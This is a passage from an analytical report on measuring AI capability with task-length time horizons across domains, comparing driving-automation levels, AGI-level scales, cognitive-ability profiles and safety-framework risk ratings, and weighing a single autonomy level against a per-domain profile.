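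These figures don't show that computer use fell further behind, because the curve describes software tasks and nobody has fitted one for computer use. The two OSWorld benchmarks suggest that a computer-use curve would have a different shape. Their typical tasks take about 2.6 and 96 minutes, and most of that range lies in the flat stretch of the software curve. If difficulty barely rose there for computer use too, the slope between the benchmarks should be about 0.2, but the observed slopes were 0.57 to 0.71. This is only weak evidence, because OSWorld 2.0 may be harder for reasons other than length, such as its many checkpoints.

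If a system's time horizon is "50 times shorter" in one domain than in another, the jobs it can do half the time are much smaller there, measured in human minutes. This does not mean that the system is 50 times worse in that domain, or that the two domains are as far apart as any other pair with the same ratio.

Nguyen and Fithian call this problem comparability and distinguish it from predictiveness, which is whether human time predicts difficulty at all. Human time predicts difficulty well overall in software but not in video. They also cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that result holds, software is an exception, and most domains in a profile would need a measure other than human time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics could be one of them.

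### Lewis's argument about units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Saying how much better one system is than another requires a scale whose steps are all the same size, like degrees Celsius. A person who gets six questions out of ten right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but is not 50% better. A test only loosely connected to an ability can still rank people by that ability, but measuring how far apart they are requires a nearly perfect connection.

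Time horizons look like an exception, because zero minutes is a real zero and two hours is twice one hour. Lewis replies that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, roughly as

$$\text{time} \propto 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

Studies of test-takers find this kind of pattern, with a person's ability multiplying or dividing their completion times. The maintainers METR studied, who were far faster than newcomers on their own code, also fit it. If Lewis is right, each doubling of the horizon reflects a roughly equal gain in ability, so the exponential growth in METR's chart represents steady progress.

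METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Lewis points out that if ability were measured directly in hours, this minor update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He considers that absurd, though he acknowledges that the confidence intervals at this end of the scale are very wide.

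The same gap between two systems can look large or moderate depending on the scale. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of raw score on METR's suite, so two systems whose horizons differ 50-fold would score about 34 points apart. Lewis does not claim that the logarithmic scale is the true one, and he accepts that one could instead treat time as the real measure of ability.

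Some comparisons hold despite Lewis's argument. An autonomy level depends only on whether a system's horizon reaches eight hours, so it requires only the order of horizons. The two-year lag of computer use behind software doesn't depend on the units either, because stretching or squeezing the scale in the same way for both domains doesn't change the date on which software passed 18 minutes. But the lag does depend on 18 minutes meaning the same thing in both domains, and Lewis's point that a two-hour task might take other people one hour or four applies fully to that assumption.

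The differences in growth rates are less certain. Lewis suggests that HCAST separates stronger from weaker systems more sharply than the single-step tasks in METR's original suite, because HCAST tasks are chains of steps. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Constant progress would then look faster once systems reached the longer tasks, which could explain part of the acceleration METR saw in 2024. At the older doubling time of 196 days, software horizons would grow 3.6-fold a year, and their ratio to METR's Tesla horizons would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of fivefold.

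### Why real gaps exist

A horizon curve can't show why agents fail more often on longer tasks. An agent might run the same risk of a mistake in every minute, so that long tasks give it more chances to fail, or long tasks might more often contain an obstacle the agent can never get past. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that both explanations can produce the same curve. This ambiguity arises for METR's software tasks, where the 80% horizon is typically less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. The Project Euler curves fall too steeply for a constant risk alone to explain them.

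Repeated runs help separate the explanations. An agent that fails at random will often fail a task it has just solved, while one that fails only at fixed obstacles will solve the same tasks again. For five leading models in METR's 2025 data, Zhao found that repeated success was more common than a constant risk of failure would predict. In the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Few benchmarks in other domains have enough published repeated runs for this test, so the evidence on causes comes mainly from comparing cases.

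**Ease of checking.** Training works best on tasks that a program can score, which helps explain the fast growth in programming and mathematics and the weaker results on judgment tasks. This doesn't explain the gap in computer use, because scripts score OSWorld tasks too. Checking is harder in the physical world. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a robot whose grasping program reports success while the cup is still on the shelf. The robot has to confirm separately that the movement ended, that it had the intended effect and that the user got what they asked for. Since training drives growth, gaps caused by differences in ease of checking are the most likely to widen.

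**Perception and fine control.** METR cites poor perception as one reason horizons for visual computer use are so short. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The same model's software horizon was about two hours, 60 times as long. This is stronger evidence of a real difference between domains than a comparison of programming models with self-driving cars, because it compares one model across two domains. Perception probably explains more of the gap in robotics than in computer use, where models that read web pages as text did no better.

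When errors do serious damage, as in driving, a system needs a higher success rate, which shortens its usable time horizon. With a logistic slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the 98% horizon is about 1/90 as long as the 50% horizon. Two domains with the same 50% horizon could therefore differ more in usable horizon than software and computer use differ in measured horizon. Damaging errors may also slow growth in the horizon, since a company can't let cars crash as freely as it lets test programs fail.

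The need for context may account for much of the difference between METR's time horizon of a workweek and the 2.2 hours on OpenAI's internal work. Lee notes that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done the job well. An experienced employee works faster with context, and an agent without it fails more often. Both effects shorten the measured time horizon.

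Differences in time horizons between domains depend as much on people's strengths as on AI's weaknesses. Epoch AI points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR mentions a suggestion that chess engines may have horizons of years. Horizons are long in these cases partly because people are slow at the tasks, and short for desktop tasks partly because people are quick at them. A model that was equally good at everything would still have different horizons in different domains, because people are better at some things than others.

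## How published scales treat uneven ability

Designers of other rating scales have also had to deal with uneven ability. A car may be able to drive itself on a motorway but not in a city centre, and a language model may have extensive knowledge but retain nothing between sessions. Anyone who rates such a system has to decide whether a level applies to the whole system or to part of it, and how to combine the ratings of the parts if they want a single result.

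### Driving levels

SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, introduced its levels of driving automation in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels by how the system and the person share the driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
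| 0 | No sustained part of the driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in stated conditions and can stop safely by itself if something goes wrong | Rides as a passenger |
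| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could drive | Rides as a passenger |

SAE International assigns levels of driving automation to a car's features, so the car's level at any moment depends on which feature is in use. One car can have Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, Level 2 assistance on highways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. It is at Level 0 when the driver switches them all off.

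A feature's level also applies only within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. One example in SAE International's 2018 edition is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a fixed route and only by day. Levels 1 to 4 all allow such limits, so an accurate description of a feature at these levels must give both the level and the conditions. SAE International calls this pair a usage specification.

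SAE International's driving automation levels are easy to misread as a ranking when they are given without operating conditions. Level 4 shuttles have run on closed tracks at airports for decades, while a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in bad weather needs much more advanced technology. SAE says that the levels don't rank features by merit or sophistication, and it rules out fractional levels such as 2.5.

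Manufacturers assign SAE International's driving automation levels according to what they designed a feature to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 is therefore at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 5 feature keeps its level if it comes to a road it can't handle. SAE considers it impractical to specify tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level.

An SAE driving automation level does not indicate how reliable a system is. Tesla's FSD fits the definition of Level 2 because the driver has to supervise it. Its 50% horizon grew at least eightfold between versions 10 and 14, but its level stayed the same. SAE International also has no rule for combining the levels of several features, so a list of a car's feature levels doesn't show what share of ordinary trips the car could complete by itself.

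*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to software agents. Its five levels describe autonomy from the user's point of view, and developers choose the level for a given set of abilities and a given environment. A developer could make an agent with a workweek horizon ask for approval at every step, or let an agent with a ten-minute horizon run unsupervised. Under this definition, a long horizon may be a reason to give an agent a higher level, but it doesn't determine the level.

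SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and users' commands and do not govern themselves. Autonomy levels based on time horizons use "autonomy" to mean the length of work that a system can complete. They could still borrow SAE's usage specification, with each level stated alongside its domain, the tools the agent had and the success rate.

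### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". The scale ranks ability, although *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes it as analogous to the driving levels. Morris and colleagues rate a system's performance (how well it does a task compared with people) separately from its generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance).

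Performance has six levels, from 0 for no AI to 5 for superhuman. The thresholds for general systems, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise them, are:

| Level | Performance required on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

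Morris and colleagues placed the leading systems of about 2024 at Level 1, Emerging. Their scale classes each system as either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. In the version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

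A general system can fail some tasks without losing its level, because it has to reach the threshold only on most of them. How many it can fail depends on what "most" means. Let *q*ᵢ be a system's percentile on task *i* out of *n* tasks, θ the threshold for level ℓ, and *m* the share of tasks that counts as most. One way to write the rule is

$$\text{level} = \max\Big\{\ell : \frac{\#\{i : q_i \ge \theta_\ell\}}{n} \ge m\Big\}$$

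For illustration, suppose that a system's percentiles on ten tasks are 99, 99, 95, 93, 92, 91, 60, 30, 10 and 0.

| Share of tasks that counts as "most" | Level |
|---|---|
| 60% | Expert |
| 70% | Competent |
| 80% | Below Competent |

The same results give three different levels. At 60%, the system would remain an Expert even if it scored zero on all four of its weakest tasks.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, describes the scale as setting a minimum performance threshold across tasks. This matches Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary if the threshold applies to most tasks. If it applied to every task, the zero alone would keep the example system off the upper levels.

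According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues say physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required. A language model that can't drive or control a robot arm could therefore still reach the highest general level. Poor computer use would count against it, because desktop work isn't physical, but a high enough success rate on other tasks would outweigh that.

The two-way split between narrow and general also gives the same label to a system that falls just short of "most tasks" and one that only plays Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the split for this reason and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. These levels distinguish the two systems, but agents at the same level could still have different strengths. For example, one could program but not use a desktop, while another could do the reverse.

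### Profiles of cognitive abilities

Other proposals measure a set of mental abilities and report a result for each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

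Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, lists the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues score:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 each an "AGI Score" between 0% and 100%, where 100% means AGI and each domain contributes up to 10 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, describes the resulting profile as "jagged", with high proficiency in domains that depend on knowledge and critical deficits in others, notably storing long-term memories.

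A total of 100% loses no information about the profile, because a system can only get it with full marks in every domain. Below that, a total says surprisingly little about the weakest domain. If the other nine domains are perfect, a system with a total of *S* percent has a score in its weakest domain of

$$x_{\min} = \max(0,\ 10S - 900)$$

If the system is equally good at everything, its weakest domain is also at *S*.

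| Total score | Weakest domain, lowest possible score | Weakest domain, highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

A system with a total of 90% might therefore lack one of the ten abilities. Reynolds objects to the equal weights for this reason. In his example, a system scores 90% on processing speed, which earns 9 points, and zero on storing long-term memories. He doubts that a system counts as generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new across sessions, and says that many current models can't. They compensate by using very long inputs or searching external records. He still considers the framework a major improvement on leaderboards for single skills.

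An average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions this on the grounds that an extreme deficiency in one domain usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. It compares models under a range of aggregation rules that differ only in an exponent *p*. The standard rule of this kind is the power mean, which for domain scores *x*ᵢ is

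$$A_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains count for more, until only the weakest matters. The next table applies the rule to two invented systems, one that scores 80 in all ten domains and another that scores 88 in nine and 8 in the tenth.

| Aggregation rule | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 80 | 80 |
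| Geometric mean (*p* approaches 0) | 80 | 69 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 80 | 44 |
| Minimum (*p* approaches −∞) | 80 | 8 |

The two systems have the same average, but one's minimum is a tenth of the other's. Neither measure is more accurate, because the choice of exponent is a judgment about how far one ability can make up for another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* plots a model's score against *p*, which at least shows how much its rating depends on that judgment.

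*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes something close to a minimum. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction, and takes a system's worst result within each family. The outcome is a list of scores *F*, one for each family *f*. A system reaches level ℓ only if every score passes the threshold for its family:

$$F_f \ge \theta_{f,\ell} \quad \text{for every family } f$$

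This rule loses different information than an average does. With a threshold of 50 in every family, neither the uneven system above nor a system that scored 8 in every family would reach the level. The level also doesn't show which family held a system back, though the list of scores does. Since each family has its own threshold, designers must also decide how much memory belongs at the same level as a given amount of reasoning.

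Under any of these rules, Hendrycks and colleagues' scores would still not measure how long a task a system can complete. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that their definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough to meet it. A model could score highly on memory and reasoning tests and still lose track of its instructions halfway through a day's work, as agents did on OSWorld 2.0.

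Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) builds on "Levels of AGI". The paper criticises earlier benchmarks for covering only part of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. Its taxonomy has ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The proposed protocol tests systems on tasks for each faculty, gives the same tasks to a representative sample of people, and places the systems within the range of human results. Many of the tests had not yet been written. In a blog post of the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build them.

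Comparing systems with people in this way requires human scores but no human times, so it would work for video questions, where length barely predicts difficulty. The result still depends on which people are used for comparison. Google DeepMind's protocol calls for a representative sample, Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. If one adult in twenty could program, a system only as good as the weakest of these programmers would be at the 95th percentile of all adults but at the bottom of the skilled ones. Time horizons have the same weakness, since the Project Euler results changed with the number of fastest solvers in the baseline.

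Placing a system in the human range for each faculty gives ten positions. Combining them into one level would require an aggregation rule like those above, and the same choice about how much a weak faculty should count.

### Risk levels in safety frameworks

AI developers use levels to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers risk areas including biological and chemical capabilities, cyber security and AI self-improvement. A model can reach a threshold in one area without reaching it in the others.

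In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. In cyber security, this means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High threshold.

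The definition refers to working without guidance, so it partly covers autonomy, but only in cyber security. Astra solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks on the robot benchmark RoboDojo. Calling it "a Critical model" without naming the area would leave out the most important part of the rating.

In effect, OpenAI bases precautions on a model's highest rating in any area, not on an average. Reaching Critical in cyber security was enough to require stronger safeguards during Astra's development and before its release, whatever its level in other areas. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* uses the opposite rule, in which the weakest ability sets the level. Taking the highest level makes sense for a scale of danger, since being poor at biology doesn't make a model that can break into well-protected systems any less dangerous.

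The ratings omit some information that a time horizon would include or at least imply. A model can improve a great deal without crossing a threshold. At the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, a cyber security horizon would become almost two and a half times as long in six months, and a model at the start of that period could have the same High rating as one at the end. The ratings also don't include a success rate. A model that finds and exploits a new flaw in one attempt out of ten might get the same rating as one that does so nearly every time, because defenders can't count on an attacker trying only once.

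A rating doesn't show how strong the evidence was or whether the decision was close. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, run further evaluations and concluded that the model met the threshold.

Astra's Critical rating refers to what the model could do with the right tools and access, not to what customers can do with the product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions because Astra met the threshold. The more effective those protections are, the less the rating reflects ordinary use. The driving levels instead describe the role that designers intended for a feature, whatever the underlying technology could do.

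### Scales based on task duration

A few published classifications use task length, but only some name a domain. *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online survey page about AI agents, includes a rough taxonomy that sorts tasks by length. The page introduces the subject with examples from several kinds of work, such as research and software development. Using the taxonomy to rate systems would require choosing a success rate and deciding which tasks count.

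The same page opens by quoting METR's 2025 estimate that horizons double about every seven months. The quoted sentence gives the success rate but not the domain, so someone who reads only the quotation could easily think it applies to all kinds of tasks. METR names the domain, software, on the page where it publishes its estimates.

Ngo's "1-month AGI" comes closer to a scale of levels, but it covers tasks in general, so an uneven system is hard to place. A system with a horizon of a workweek in software and 20 minutes in computer use could be a "1-week AGI" or a "20-minute AGI", depending on how much of all work it must be able to do. "Levels of AGI" has the same difficulty with "most tasks".

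*The Customer Is the Builder* avoids the difficulty by using its workday-to-workyear series to discuss software. The levels have a clear meaning there, but a workday level for desktop work would need its own measurement.

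## One level or a profile: the arguments and a worked example

A made-up example shows how much a single autonomy level depends on the method used to calculate it. Suppose a system has 50% horizons of 16 hours in software, 8 hours in mathematics, 1 hour on a driving-like task and 20 minutes in computer use. Suppose also that a ladder has four levels, with A for horizons under an hour, B for one to four hours, C for four to eight and D for anything longer. These cut-offs are arbitrary.

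Domain by domain, the system is at level D in software, C in mathematics, B on the driving-like task and A in computer use. Giving it one level requires an aggregation rule, which turns the four horizons into one figure. At 50% success, four common rules produce four different levels:

| Aggregation rule | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20 min (A) | 4 min (A) | 2 h (B) |
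| Geometric mean | 2.6 h (B) | 31 min (A) | 14 h (D) |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.3 h (C) | 1.3 h (B) | 49 h (D) |
| Maximum | 16 h (D) | 3.2 h (B) | 128 h (D) |

The 80% column assumes a slope β of 0.6 in every domain, which makes each 80% horizon about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The last column assumes that the driving-like horizon doubles once during the year, roughly the rate at which Tesla's has been growing, and that the others double every four months, roughly the rate for software.

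The level depends as much on the aggregation rule as on the system. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the longest horizon. If the software horizon doubled to 32 hours, the mean would rise from 6.3 to 10.3 hours and the system would move to level D, while doubling the computer-use horizon would add only five minutes. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the four horizons, rises by 19% when any one of them doubles. But it depends on which domains are included. Removing computer use would make it 5 hours, and adding cyber security at 16 hours and science questions at 8 hours to the original four would make it 4.2 hours. Either change would move the system from level B to level C, although its abilities would be the same.

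Weighting the domains equally is also a choice. According to Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, remote work makes up about 35% of the tasks in the US economy by some measures, and software makes up a smaller share. A mean weighted by paid work would give software much less than the quarter it gets here.

The minimum and the maximum each depend on a single domain, and which domain that is can change. A year later, the invented system's weakest domain would be the driving-like task, at 2 hours, because computer use would have reached 2.7 hours. Another problem with the maximum is that any task computers excel at can decide the level. Ho describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that gives AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days in chess. The calculation assumes a speculative link between chess ratings and human time, but it shows how the maximum could put a 1990s chess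 program at level D.

### The case for one level

The best evidence for a single level is that AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on very different ones. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). If the abilities were separate, the correlation between categories would be much lower.

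This agreement is what lets Epoch AI sum up each model in a single Epoch Capabilities Index score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying approach, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. In the version of the formula in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

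Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. METR's model has the same form, with the log of the horizon in place of capability and the log of human time in place of difficulty. But in the index, difficulty is estimated from the models' own scores instead of human times, so the index can include video questions, for which no one has a valid horizon.

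The scores behind the index also seem to have a simple structure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that explain the most variance between models. The first sum had positive weights on all the benchmarks and explained about half of the variance. The second was borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise.

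The index tracks time horizons as well. According to Epoch AI, the rate Naam relies on, about five points per doubling, already held roughly when the index came out. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, uses this relationship to forecast horizons. A straight line relating Anthropic's own version of the index to the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons accounted for more than 99% of the variation. A similar fit for 80% horizons predicted 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, while METR's chart shows 4 hours for an early version. The forecast was too long by a factor of 1.4, or about half a doubling, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a measured horizon.

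A single figure would lose very little information for some pairs of domains. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Anthropic's models on separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Claude models have consistently done better in software than their general score suggests, and worse in mathematics, but the mathematics index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was within one point of the general one. If five points also correspond to a doubling of the time horizon in mathematics, a one-point difference changes the horizon by only 15%.

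One figure also takes less work to produce and is easier to compare. Epoch AI needs only four benchmark results to place a model on its index, while a profile of horizons requires data on how long humans take to do tasks in every domain. A buyer choosing among ten models in four domains would have to compare 40 horizons, each with an uncertainty interval, and might find that no model leads in all four. A ranking on one task suite is more reliable than the horizons behind it. As METR points out, models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the error in comparing two models is somewhat smaller than the error in either horizon.

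### The case against one level

A high rank correlation between two domains means that models fall in nearly the same order in both, not that they can do equally long tasks in both. If every model's computer-use horizon were one-fiftieth of its software horizon, the rank correlation would be 1, but a model with a 40-hour software horizon would have a computer-use horizon of only 48 minutes.

The index can't show such a gap because it compares models with one another. According to Epoch AI, the index reflects how difficult tasks are on average for AI systems, not for people. If all models are much worse than people at using a computer, computer-use benchmarks get a high difficulty rating, and no model's score is lower as a result.

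A common factor and unequal horizons are therefore compatible. One way to connect them is

$$\log_2 h_{m,d} = \frac{C_m - D_d}{\kappa_d}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon of model *m* in domain *d*, in minutes, *D* is the index score at which that horizon is one minute, and κ is the number of index points that doubles it. For software, κ is about 5. If it were also 5 for computer use, the 50-fold gap that METR found in 2025 would be worth 28 points. That is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models whose scores Epoch AI fixes to set the scale.

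If κ were the same everywhere, one index score and a list of difficulties would be enough to calculate every horizon. But horizons grow at different rates across domains, so κ differs and the gaps between horizons change as models improve. Video questions have no usable κ, because length barely predicts success. Tesla's driving software can't take the benchmarks, so it has no index score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

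The correlations are also partly due to models improving over time. Epoch AI notes that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank similarly on almost any test. The same problem affects the 99% fit between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons, because two quantities that both rise steadily with release date will fall close to a line whether or not one explains the other. The forecast for Mythos Preview is better evidence, although it covers only one model, from the same developer.

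In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, the second component, which is the largest pattern after the common factor, separates domains that a single level would merge. It has positive weights for computer-use benchmarks (0.35 for OSWorld) and negative weights for Video-MME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Neither OSWorld nor Video-MME is among the 12 benchmarks that carry 80% of the weight in the first component. Most of those 12 test question answering, mathematics or code, so the "general" factor may describe these skills much better than it describes computer use.

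Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from the nearest matches in its data, which could make models look more alike than they are. The number of factors a study finds also depends on the tests it uses. *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies that disagree. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that omit important abilities.

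Even a strong common factor would not show why abilities rise together. Epoch AI distinguishes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

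The difference matters because giving a system a single level implies something about how it would do on work it hasn't been tested on. In a deep world, a system at the workday level on known tasks would probably do well on unfamiliar ones. In a contingent world, we could infer little from its level about tasks its developer had neglected. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A benchmark for something unusual would be a stronger test, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for them.

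A single level can lead people to trust a system too much in one domain and too little in another. With β at 0.6, if the maximum puts the invented system at level D and someone gives it an eight-hour desktop job, its chance of success is about 6%. If the minimum puts it at level A and a company therefore doesn't use it for hour-long programming tasks, the company misses out on a system that would complete 92% of them.

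Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that may overrate current models. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, while the 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal research work is about 2.2 hours. Part of that difference may come from how each side counts human time. Ho notes that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet in 2025 systems with one-hour software horizons had not taken over people's email. Writing a useful reply often depends on earlier conversations, or on preferences the system has no information about.

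### Compromises

The simplest compromise is to name the domain, as in "level D in software". This needs no aggregation rule but still discards information. The invented system's mathematics horizon of 8 hours is on the boundary between C and D, so an error of a few minutes could change the level. Printing the horizon next to the level would solve this. A level for one domain also does not show how the system would do on a job that mixes domains.

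For mixed jobs, one could use the system's lowest level among only the domains the job needs. The invented system would be at level D for a programming job, C for one that combines programming with mathematics, and A for any job that involves the screen. One reason to focus on the weakest skill is that METR expects when and how fast AI automates AI research, or the wider economy, to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

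However, this rule ignores how much of the job falls in the weak domain. Suppose an eight-hour job consists of programming and a single stretch of computer use. If the two parts succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the job is the product of the chances for each part:

$$P(\text{job}) = \prod_d p_d(t_d)$$

Here *t* is the human time that the job needs in domain *d*, and *p* is the logistic model's success rate at that length. With the invented horizons and β at 0.6, the results are:

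| Computer use within the eight hours | Chance of completing the job | Level by the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | D |
| 2 minutes | 57% | A |
| 20 minutes | 33% | A |
| 2 hours | 12% | A |

Two minutes at the screen lower the system's chance of success by only eight percentage points, but they drop its level from D to A. The product distinguishes cases that the minimum treats as equal. But it requires a breakdown of each job, and it probably overstates the system's chance of success, because the parts of a real job are seldom independent. Ho points out that when large tasks are split into small ones, each piece depends on context from the others, and it becomes hard to tell which piece caused a failure.

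A third option is to publish a headline figure with the profile next to it, as Epoch AI does. It calculates a general index and separate ones for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as expected of a model at 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch AI gives a model a domain score only if it has results on at least two benchmarks in that domain. The general index included almost no cyber security tests, so Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks to build the cyber security score.

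This profile is useful for showing where a model is stronger or weaker than competing models. It can't show whether capability is growing faster in one domain than in another, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A profile of time horizons can show such differences in growth, as long as the human times in each domain are comparable enough.

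Most people may still see only the headline figure. Newsroom America's account of the November update cites MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted METR's original plot because its measures were complex. A general index would be a safer headline figure than a software horizon, since nobody can mistake a score of 155 for a number of hours. Readers could see from the index which model is stronger and from the profile what the model can do.

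### How finely to divide the work

Anyone using a profile has to decide how many entries it should have. The success rates of OpenAI's agents ranged from 25% to 79% across kinds of research work, as wide a range as one might expect between domains. On that evidence, "AI research" needs its own profile. Inference code could then be split by programming language or type of chip, and those entries could be split further indefinitely.

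Even if a domain is defined by shared inputs, tools and ways of being judged, agents' success can vary widely within it. Monitoring a training run and launching one use much the same inputs and tools, but agents succeeded at launching less than half as often as at monitoring. The usual domain labels may also fail to mark the important boundaries. In Epoch AI's data, results on benchmarks in the same category agreed only slightly more than results on benchmarks in different categories.

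Dividing further also makes each estimate less precise. On the 228 tasks of METR's 1.1 suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 covers a 4.3-fold range. If precision grows with the square root of the number of tasks, splitting the suite into four equal domains would make each interval twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, so each would cover an 18-fold range. The 50-fold gap between software and computer use would still be detectable, but a twofold difference between, say, machine learning and web development would not.

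Measuring more domains also distorts the minimum and the maximum. Suppose a system has the same true horizon in ten domains and each measurement is typically off by a factor of two. The lowest result would typically be about a third of the true horizon, and the highest about three times the true horizon. Dividing the same work into more domains would therefore lower a level based on the minimum and raise one based on the maximum.

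Repeated runs could help decide when to stop splitting a domain. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and always failed others, so something besides length affects whether it succeeds. If researchers can find a feature that predicts which tasks it will fail, that feature is a good basis for a split. If a system succeeds about half the time on each task, its success rate doesn't differ between tasks, and splitting the domain would only widen the intervals.

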